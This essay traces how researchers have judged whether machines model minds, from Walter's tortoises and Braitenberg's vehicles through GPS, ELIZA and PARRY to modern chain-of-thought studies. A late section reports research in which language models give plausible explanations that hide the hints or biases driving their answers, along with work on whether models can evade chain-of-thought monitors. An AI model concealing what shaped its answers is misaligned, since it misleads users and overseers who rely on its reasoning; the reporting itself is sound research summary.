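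One newspaper reported that the tortoises could think, climb stairs, dance a jig and give an electric shock if someone disturbed them when they were "not playful". A BBC newsreel told viewers that Elsie went home to recharge when her batteries began to fail. Walter had designed her to do this. As the batteries ran down, her amplifiers would weaken and the bright lamp in her hutch would stop repelling her. But Holland found no record that the full cycle ever succeeded, and he believes that someone almost certainly disabled her steering so that she would go straight home in the film. Walter admitted that most tortoises, if left alone, would run out of power on the way.

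At a scientific meeting in 1955, Walter let the tortoises loose among the audience. They went towards the women's pale stockings and avoided the men's dark trousers, according to an account quoted by Dawson. Pale stockings reflect more light, but spectators could easily have thought the tortoises preferred women.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg wrote about this kind of mistake in *Vehicles* (1984), a series of thought experiments. One of his simplest vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Its behavior depends on how wires connect the sensors to the motors.

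Suppose a light is ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. With excitatory wiring, each wheel's speed in centimetres a second equals the reading it receives. With inhibitory wiring, light slows the wheel, and its speed is, say, 10 minus the reading. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the vehicle turns left at (right speed − left speed) ÷ 10 radians a second. In this example it turns at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, a second, to the left or right depending on the wiring.

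| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | In stronger light | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, excitatory | 6 | 4 | Away from the light | Speeds up | A coward |
| Crossed, excitatory | 4 | 6 | Towards the light | Speeds up | Aggressive |
| Straight, inhibitory | 4 | 6 | Towards the light | Slows down | Loves the light |
| Crossed, inhibitory | 6 | 4 | Away from the light | Slows down | An explorer |

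The "coward" drives quickly away from the light and slows down in dark places, so it spends most of its time there. The "aggressive" vehicle curves towards the light and hits it at speed, "as if it wanted to destroy" it, according to a passage quoted by the University of Sussex. But if the light is straight ahead, both sensors read the same, and the coward drives into it too. Braitenberg expected that readers would be unable to resist using psychological words for the vehicles, even though they knew how little he had put inside them.

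The example also shows why it is hard to infer a vehicle's wiring from its behaviour. Crossed excitatory wires and straight inhibitory wires both turn the vehicle towards the light, and at this moment they produce the same wheel speeds. An observer could tell them apart only by waiting to see whether the vehicle speeds up or slows down as it gets closer.

Braitenberg called the general point the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to Sarah Lawrence College. It is easier to invent a mechanism and watch what it does than to work out a mechanism from its behaviour. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) quotes his two observations in support. The first is that many different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, so nobody can be certain which one is at work without looking inside. The second is that people who analyse a mechanism from outside "tend to over estimate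 its complexity". He presented the second as a psychological consequence of the first, without an experiment, and Swarthmore asked its students to test it by having three people describe some robots.

Invention is "downhill" only if the inventor can build the vehicle and watch it, because predicting its path on paper can be hard. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, Braitenberg introduced the vehicles in 32 pages, and Yoshimi and colleagues later took a 250-page book to work out the patterns the vehicles can produce.

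### Shakey, the "electronic person"

Braitenberg's simplest vehicles respond only to what their sensors detect at the moment. Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, could plan several steps ahead. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and range finder on top, and a large computer controlled it by radio. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them.

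In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe how the robot's software worked. The computer stored statements about the robot's surroundings, such as which room a box was in. A program called STRIPS compared these with the goal and looked for actions that would reduce the difference. For example, to push a block off a platform, Shakey first had to get onto the platform, so the plan began with pushing a ramp into place. STRIPS took this strategy from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which they had offered as a theory of human problem-solving. Shakey had this one real connection with psychology, although its makers mainly wanted to combine the separate branches of AI in one robot.

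In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that the robot Shakey had circuits for sensation, reason, language, memory and ego, which corresponded "quite closely to basic human faculties". He used "ego" for the part of the system that started, stopped and checked the others. He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. He quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

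The real Shakey worked in half a dozen specially prepared rooms. The team painted large blocks so the camera could pick out their edges, and fitted dark baseboards to help the robot correct its position. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, says that on a very good day it could make and carry out a block-pushing plan over several hours. Feigenbaum estimates that it probably travelled less than a kilometre in its working life. Darrach described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which it would have covered that distance in under ten minutes.

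Darrach also reported that people who kept moving the platform felt that an intelligent machine was hunting them. Shakey's persistence came from a simple loop. To take it through a doorway, the computer went down a list of conditions, carried out the action beside the first true condition, and started again from the top. If Shakey was in front of the open door, it drove through. If it was only near the door, it lined itself up, and if it was somewhere else, it drove to the door. If someone had dragged Shakey away, this loop would have brought it straight back without any determination.

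### Cog

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that robots like Shakey relied too much on planning from an internal description of the world. His early robots reacted directly to what their sensors detected, as Walter's tortoises had. In 1993 he and his colleagues began building Cog, a humanoid with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. They wanted both to make a capable robot and to study human cognition by building theories of it into a machine. They argued that human thinking depends on having a human body and dealing with other people, so a machine that modelled it would need a similar body and similar dealings with people.

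Some parts of Cog followed human biology closely. Each eye had one camera with a wide view and another for detail, a rough counterpart to the sharp centre of human vision. Cog learned to reach for an object by comparing where its hand ended up with where its eyes were pointing. It could also follow a moving object with its eyes, turn a crank and work a saw. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who worked with the group, wrote about the project in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (1994). Cog achieved a set of separate skills, which researchers can use to test theories of reaching or eye movement but not of consciousness.

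Brooks knew how easily observers misread robots. In a 1997 documentary quoted by Dawson, he said that one of his earlier machines seemed to have goals and to chase prey, but was only many simple processes interacting. He wondered whether the same might be true of people, "Maybe that's all there is", but admitted that he could not live as if he believed it. His robots show that simple processes can look like goals, but evidence that people work the same way would have to come from studying people.

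By late 2026, general-purpose AI models could control humanoid robots that handle objects, but the robots' developers generally present them as useful workers, not as models of how people move.

### When a robot is a good model of an animal

The biologist and roboticist Barbara Webb set out what builders should claim, and how to judge it, in *Can Robots Make Good Models of Biological Behaviour?* (2001). She compares models on seven dimensions:

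- **Relevance:** whether the model tests hypotheses about a real animal.
- **Level:** what its basic units stand for, such as nerve cells or whole animals.
- **Generality:** how many kinds of animal it covers.
- **Abstraction:** how much detail it leaves out.
- **Structural accuracy:** how well it represents the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour.
- **Performance match:** how closely its behaviour fits the animal's.
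- **Medium:** what it is made of, whether software or physical parts.

Webb thinks that builders should say where their model stands on each of the seven and why, but that a good model need not score highly on all of them. For robots, she recommends choosing a particular animal, testing a specific hypothesis about it, and checking that the robot's behaviour matches and predicts the animal's.

A robot can match an animal's performance without working the way the animal does. Rats that have learned to find food in one corner of a rectangular box often go to the diagonally opposite corner by mistake after they are disoriented. That corner has the same arrangement of long and short walls, and some psychologists inferred that rats store the shape of the box. Dawson describes how Lund and Miglino (1998) produced the same mistake in a small robot with eight proximity sensors wired to two motors.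 A program repeatedly varied the strengths of the connections and kept the best versions. After 30 generations, the robot reached the correct corner in 41 per cent of trials and the opposite corner in another 41 per cent.

The robot stored nothing about the shape of the box. Away from the walls it curved gently to the left, which brought it to a long wall from every starting point. It then followed the wall to a corner. The experiment shows that the mistake alone does not prove that rats have a map. But nothing connected the robot's wiring with a rat's brain, and the robot performed worse in a box of even a slightly different size.

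Webb's own work on crickets meets her criteria better. A female cricket finds a male by walking towards his song. Her ears are on her front legs and are connected by an air-filled tube, so sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube. At the pitch of the song, the two sounds combine so that the eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly. Webb built a robot with two microphones and a circuit that combined their signals in a similar way.

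Webb's robot tested the hypothesis that a cricket could recognise and locate a song with a single mechanism. Many biologists had assumed that the cricket must first recognise the song and then locate it. In Webb's model, a nerve cell on each side responds to the start of each syllable, and the cricket turns towards the side that responds first. If the syllables come too close together, the cells cannot recover in time to mark a new start. If the syllables are too far apart, the cricket seldom corrects its course. The robot would therefore follow only songs with roughly the right rhythm, without a separate part to recognise them. In tests it found the loudspeaker and did worse when the rhythm was wrong. When two loudspeakers played the song, it went to one of them, although Webb had not built in any means of choosing.

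Later experiments on crickets counted against the simplest version of this hypothesis. In *Auditory Orientation in Crickets*, Poulet and Hedwig (2005) measured how females steered while walking on a trackball. After hearing a few seconds of the male's song, the females also steered towards unattractive sounds inserted into it, which they otherwise largely ignored. Recognising the song apparently strengthens a cricket's steering towards sounds in general, so recognition and steering are at least partly separate.

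## Programs matched to the steps people report

Webb had to infer a cricket's method from the way it walked, but people can also think aloud as they work. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began using this to test computer programs. They recorded a person thinking aloud while solving a problem, wrote a program that could solve the same problem, and compared the transcript line by line with the program's trace, the printed record of its steps. Loeb and Hull had compared their machines' behavior with that of animals. Newell and Simon also wanted the intermediate steps to match, which is much closer to strong equivalence.

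Psychologists were asking people to think aloud before there were computers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the German psychologist Karl Duncker used the method to argue that people solve a problem by reformulating it repeatedly until the answer comes. Duncker could describe a stage of thought loosely, but the programs that came later had to spell out every operation in order to run.

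### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw first wrote the Logic Theorist (1956), a program that proved theorems. It worked backwards from the theorem to be proved, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that implied it. Rules of thumb, which they called heuristics, determined what it tried, so it could miss a proof that existed. They gave it 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* and it proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each.

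In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that Hao Wang's program, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 theorems. To an engineer, Wang's program was better, but Newell and Simon were also offering a theory of how people think, and people do miss proofs. Their result showed that the right combination of simple steps is enough to find proofs, which many had attributed to some mysterious insight, but it left open whether people take those steps. Psychologists had recorded people solving logic problems, but these differed from the problems given to Newell and Simon's program, so a detailed comparison had to wait.

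### "Machines that think, that learn, and that create"

In November 1957, before he had that comparison, Simon gave a talk written with Newell to the Operations Research Society of America. He announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that they would in time handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He admitted that successful programs of this kind were still very few, according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He also made four predictions for the next ten years:

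1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Dreyfus reports that in October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. But even if the first three predictions had come true on time, they would have shown only that computers could do certain tasks. The fourth was about people, and it had not come true by 1967 either. Most psychologists took up the computer model only later, once they had computers of their own.

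The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at the RAND Corporation, replied in the society's journal with *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He wrote that anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. More seriously, he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms". Simon and Newell answered that no special explanation had been needed, because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

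The reply to Bellman covers only behaviour, which doesn't settle what method produced it, as with Deep Blue. Simon wanted to claim more. Decades later he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he did not consider it a metaphor to call the mind a computer, and that programs simulating human thought were psychological theories. A psychological theory has to describe the process correctly, and the reply gave no evidence about process.

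### A logic problem, step by step

The evidence came from the General Problem Solver (GPS). In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon compared the program with an engineering student at a blackboard. The student had to turn one string of symbols into another using twelve rules, and nobody had told him that the symbols came from logic. In the version below, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", · means "and", and ⊃ means "if … then".

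Start: (R ⊃ ¬P) · (¬R ⊃ Q)

Goal: ¬(¬Q · P)

Three of the rules matter for the opening moves:

- **Rule 6** turns A ⊃ B into ¬A ∨ B, or back again.
- **Rule 7** turns (A ∨ B) · (A ∨ C) into A ∨ (B · C), or back again.
- **Rule 8** turns A · B into A alone, or into B alone.

GPS worked by means-ends analysis, a strategy later reused in Shakey's planner. It selected a difference between the current expression and the goal, then looked in a table for a rule that could reduce that kind of difference. If the rule did not fit the expression, making it fit became a new goal, which GPS worked on in the same way. In this problem, the most important difference was that R appeared in the starting expression but not in the goal.

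| Stage | GPS | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Getting rid of R | Tries rule 8 to keep the left half, and finds Q missing. Tries rule 8 again to keep the right half, and finds P missing. Drops both. | Thinks of rule 8, and drops it because it would remove either P or Q. |
| Preparing for rule 7 | Uses rule 6 on the left half, then on the right, to get (¬R ∨ ¬P) · (R ∨ Q). | Asks for rule 6 on both halves, hoping to use rule 7 next. |
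| ¬R on the left, R on the right | Uses rule 6 again on the right half, which turns R ∨ Q back into ¬R ⊃ Q. | Decides he should have used rule 6 on the left half only, and goes back to correct it. |
| Trying rule 7 | Finds that the ⊃ is in the way, and gives up this line. | Starts to apply rule 7, then notices the ⊃. |

Both were then stuck at the same expression, (¬R ∨ ¬P) · (¬R ⊃ Q). Both had also given up too soon on rule 8, which one solution uses to separate the two halves. The left half is equivalent to R ⊃ ¬P, which can be rewritten as P ⊃ ¬R. Combining this with ¬R ⊃ Q gives P ⊃ Q, and three more steps lead to the goal.

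A shared dead end is better evidence that the program works like the student than a shared answer is. Any correct method will reach the answer, but a program that worked quite differently from the student would probably have got stuck somewhere else, or not at all. However, Newell and Simon had adjusted GPS using transcripts, so some of the agreement was built in. The table also compares GPS with only one student, on part of one problem.

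They reported that the program explained everything the student did on the task, with five exceptions. The table shows two of them. GPS handled the two forms of rule 8 one after the other, while the student dismissed both in a single remark. GPS also used rule 6 a second time as if for a new purpose, while the student saw that he was undoing an earlier step.

### What Dreyfus thought the programs left out

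Dreyfus took the exceptions as signs of a different kind of thinking. Newell and Simon had suggested that the student might have considered the two forms of rule 8 separately and reported the results together. Dreyfus thought it more likely that the student had seen at once that the two halves played the same part in the problem. The transcript has one remark where GPS has two steps, which fits either account.

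Newell and Simon conceded that GPS had no mechanism corresponding to the student's change of mind about rule 6. They proposed to give it "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus replied that unless the hindsight was very selective, the program would have to recheck every earlier step each time it moved, and would soon be overwhelmed. This case seems easier to handle. When GPS used rule 6 on the right half for the second time, it produced an expression it had already had one step before. A program that compared each new expression with the earlier ones would detect the repetition. That would remove the exception, though the student may have noticed the repetition in some other way.

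Dreyfus had a stronger case against the planning method later added to GPS. Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones. The program first solved a simplified problem using only the essential rules, then used that solution as a plan. But the programmers had sorted the rules before the program ran. Dreyfus argued that if insight means telling the essential from the accidental, the programmers had supplied it. The method may still correctly describe how people plan once they know which rules matter, but it doesn't explain how they work out which ones do.

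Dreyfus found a similar gap in the transcript of a chess player, who says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" and only then begins to work through moves and replies. Dreyfus doubted that the player had found the undefended rook by checking the pieces one by one. He thought that a player is dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness makes one area look promising. He called working through the moves "counting out", and held that programs would do well only at games where counting out was enough.

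In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus of concluding that an algorithm could not exist because he could not imagine one. Papert was right about chess programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves at a speed Dreyfus had not foreseen. But that victory does not refute what Dreyfus said about people, who consider far fewer positions before a move and must somehow choose which ones to consider.

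Simon offered his own explanation of the noticing. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), he and William Chase showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. They concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which bring suitable moves to mind. On this account, much of a master's skill comes before any search, but it depends on stored patterns, which a program can have, and requires no special fringe of consciousness.

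Dreyfus also objected to how Newell and Simon handled evidence. He compared them to a Galileo whose law of falling bodies held for all but five objects. That standard is too strict for an early model of a single student, and they had called GPS only a "rather good first approximation". More convincingly, he complained that when the program's trace contained steps the student had not mentioned, Newell and Simon could suppose that the student had taken them unconsciously. Used freely, that assumption lets almost any program with too many steps fit almost any transcript.

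### McDermott and the names of program parts

Bellman had objected to words such as "think" in a speech. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott found the same problem in the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he described a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who uses one assumes what they ought to prove, and McDermott thought the name was most likely to mislead the researcher. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

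GPS was one of McDermott's examples. He wrote that its grand name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction" (quoted in C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*) and that the program should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". McDermott worked in AI himself and admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed, as Paine (2009) notes in a summary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

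The comparison with the student holds up fairly well under his test. If we rename GPS's "goals" G0034 and its "differences" G0035, the program still considers rule 8 first, prepares for rule 7 and gets stuck on the same symbol as the student, so their agreement doesn't depend on the names. But renaming does remove the suggestion that GPS could solve problems in general, or that it wanted to reach its goal.

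Another AI researcher, Philip Agre, explained why the habit persists. He wrote in the 1990s that, in practice, AI researchers aim to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as "planning" or "choosing". He did not think they were consciously deceiving anyone. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he imagines them inviting a critic of their formal definition of planning to write a better one and get it working. This answer is reasonable in engineering, where a definition is good if it leads to a useful system, but it does not help with psychology, where the definition also has to fit what people do when they plan.

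Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends McDermott's point to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to measure. A high score on a narrow set of questions can then sound like mastery of reading or reasoning. Mitchell also quotes David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as saying that one can ask it how well "it thinks it's doing". The program's output is an estimate of its chance of winning.

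### Can people report how they think?

All of this assumes that the student's words are a good guide to his thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson disputed that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the experimenters asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

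They also drew on an older study of problem-solving by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically tied a weight to a cord within a minute and swung it like a pendulum. When asked how they had thought of this, they said, for example, that it had just dawned on them. One, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging through trees. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even when he pressed them.

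Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that when we explain our own behaviour, we mostly apply common-sense theories about why people do things, much as an onlooker would.

K. Anders Ericsson and Simon answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that these experiments had asked for the wrong kind of report. The shoppers had to explain their choices afterwards, though they had never attended to the true cause, while the student at the blackboard only had to say what was passing through his mind as he worked. Ericsson and Simon held that people can do this reliably, because the information is already in their attention and they need only put it into words. Speaking may slow their thinking, but it should not change its course. Asking people to explain themselves should change it, because they have to think about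 something extra.

Later experiments support that prediction. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. People who simply thought aloud performed about as well as those who worked in silence, while those who explained their thoughts tended to do better.

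This defence limits what verbal reports can show. Ericsson and Simon accepted that when people recognise something at once, only the result enters their attention, and that practised skills leave even less to report. A transcript can therefore include the chess player's remark about the undefended piece, but not how he noticed it. Think-aloud protocols work best for slow, deliberate puzzles such as the logic problem, and a program that matches these protocols is a model of only that sort of thinking.

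Someone also has to interpret each remark, and in the early work the people who read the transcripts had often written the program being tested. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate part of this work. Their program, PAS-I, turned a person's words into a description of what that person knew at each moment. Automating the work at least requires researchers to state their rules of interpretation in advance.

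### Reading a model's chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought can look much like a think-aloud protocol, with false starts, corrections and an occasional "wait". But a person thinking aloud would go on thinking if they stopped talking, whereas a language model takes its earlier text as input when it produces each new token. The text can therefore affect the answer directly, like rough working on paper, though this doesn't show that the effect depends on what the words mean.

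The best evidence that models resemble people concerns effort. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans*, gave people and models seven kinds of problem. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Problems that took people longer also tended to produce longer chains of thought, both within each kind and across the kinds. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. Puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid changes into another and apply the same change to a new grid took the most of both.

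Nobody had trained the models to match human response times, so the result was not built in. It is evidence about relative difficulty, one of the kinds of observation that Dawson lists. But a total token count is much less informative than a sequence of steps. GPS matched the student's choice of rules and the order in which he tried them, while token counts match only how long people took. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two single digits by almost any method, so two different methods could both take longer on the harder problem. The models had also learned from people's worked solutions, which are longer for harder problems. De Varda has remarked that the models' text often contains errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation happens elsewhere in the network.

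Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They prefer to call the text a model produces before its answer "intermediate tokens", a name as neutral as McDermott's G0034. Their main argument is that developers commonly reward a model for a correct final answer regardless of that text, so the reward doesn't require the text to be a valid argument or a true record of how the model reached the answer.

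Experiments from the same group support them. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a standard search procedure, and then the path. In one version, the researchers swapped the steps between examples, so that each maze came with steps unrelated to it. The resulting models solved about as many mazes as those trained on the correct steps, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. The text these models produced before the path is therefore very unlikely to have helped by describing a search of the maze.

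A companion study, *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), compared the length of the models' text with the exact number of steps the search procedure needed for each maze. Length followed the number of steps only loosely, and mainly on mazes like those in training. The models could write very long text even for a maze with no walls. Length may therefore reflect how familiar a problem is as well as how hard it is. But these were small models trained only on mazes. Large language models have learned from a great deal of human reasoning, and their text may be more closely tied to what it describes.

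Other researchers have tested large models much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, preceded each multiple-choice question with worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) even when it was wrong. In another version the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave plausible reasons for a wrong choice, much as the shoppers had praised the stockings on the right.

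Models trained to write long chains of thought did better, but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Models can also describe their own method incorrectly when asked directly, as one did after adding two numbers.

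The text a model writes does sometimes affect its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, but when they made the hints so complicated that the model had to calculate to use them, it wrote out the calculation.

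Ericsson and Simon drew a similar distinction for people. A chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs the text to reach its answer, and poor evidence about influences that can act without the text. Even a faithful chain of thought is evidence only about the model. To claim that people reason in the same way, researchers have to compare it step by step with what people say, as Newell and Simon did with their program and the student's transcript.

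Researchers can now collect many more transcripts of people thinking aloud than Newell and Simon could. For *Scaling up the Think-Aloud Method* (2025), Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and turned each one into a map of the combinations the person had tried. These maps agreed moderately well with those made by human readers.

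## Machines that converse and pass psychological tests

Newell and Simon judged a program by comparing its steps with a person's. Alan Turing had already proposed the imitation game, a test that doesn't involve comparing steps, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Both try to pass as the human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is.

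### What Turing's test was meant to settle

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing. *Understanding Is a Process* explains that he replaced it with a question about something people can observe, partly because thinking is hard to define. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes his reasoning as an appeal to consistency, since we have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent if we cannot tell the machine from the human. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and so would soon identify a machine that could talk about only one subject.

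Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might think, but very differently from a person. He considered the objection strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. He therefore never meant the test to settle whether machines think the way people do. Passing it does not even require weak equivalence, since the machine only has to give answers that a person might give, rather than match any particular person's. The philosopher Ned Block later objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies.

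Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right choice after five minutes. People have often treated this prediction as the pass mark, by which a machine would pass if it fooled 30 per cent of interrogators.

### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program at MIT that held conversations by typewriter. It followed a script, a separate set of rules that anyone could replace. According to *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), people have confused the program with its most famous script, DOCTOR, for sixty years. DOCTOR imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions.

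Weizenbaum shows how the program would handle the sentence "You are very helpful":

1. It looks up each word in a list of keywords and finds "you". It swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first template for that keyword, which is any words, then "I remind you of", then any words. The sentence does not fit.
3. It tries the next template, which is any words, then "I are", then any words. This one fits, and the last part is "very helpful".
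4. It puts that part into a reply stored with the template and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next time a sentence fits the same template, the program uses a different stored reply, so it does not repeat itself too soon. The procedure does not depend on what "helpful" means. If the user had typed a nonsense word instead, the program would have returned it in the same place.

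Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", and the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it may type something like "Please go on", or return to an earlier remark. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program types a seemingly insightful question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had stored a reworded copy of her earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", and used the copy when it found no keyword in "Bullies".

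Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The program's user likewise supplies the knowledge and purpose behind its replies.

Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, recalls that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well ELIZA kept up an illusion, but she may just not have wanted him to read what she typed. He also reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In 1976 he wrote that short exposures to the program "could induce powerful delusional thinking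 in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Weizenbaum gave only anecdotes, whereas later surveys have asked large numbers of people whether they believe machines have minds. He had also told users to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to step out of that role, and the replies quickly got worse when they did. The printed conversations may also make the program look better than it was. Digital Humanities Now's *Conversations about conversational code* (2026) summarises a study in which Mark Marino and colleagues examined the recovered source code and found that the famous examples had been edited.

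The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read human qualities into a simple program. Weizenbaum argued that the test of understanding should be whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it threw away nearly everything the user typed.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum explained ELIZA to show how simple it was, whereas the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby offered his program PARRY as a theory of paranoia. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* that a paranoid person's first priority is to detect malevolence in whatever other people say.

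PARRY searched each message for phrases it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised anger, and a threat of electric shock raised fear. Mistrust depended on fear and anger. A friendly or neutral message lowered all three numbers. The program then chose a reply from a prepared list according to the topic and the three numbers. If anger was high, it might type "Do you know what you are doing?"

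Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the program. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf also asked 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who answered, 32 were right.

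Both groups did about as well as chance, but the samples were small. Colby and Hilf calculated that as many as two thirds of all psychiatrists might have been able to tell the difference. The judges also had to rely on other people's questions, and the interviewers had no reason to ask anything that would expose a program. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves. In a later trial ten psychiatrists did so, and five identified the program correctly, but ten judges are too few to show much.

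PARRY's role helped it the same way ELIZA's did. When a doctor asked how it liked the hospital, it answered "I don't communicate very much with others." Most people who gave that answer would seem not to have understood the question, but a paranoid patient would just seem guarded.

Colby and Hilf held that a simulation explains a process once judges cannot distinguish the two. The trial does not support that, because a program with a good stock of evasive replies and no numbers representing fear or anger might have fooled the judges just as well. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes a more useful earlier experiment, in which judges rated how paranoid the patients and different versions of the program seemed. Such ratings can show whether changing one part of the program changes its behaviour as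 the theory predicts.

### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

Language models revived interest in Turing's original game. In a simpler version, an interrogator talks to one partner for five minutes and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2024) found in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and actual humans 67 per cent.

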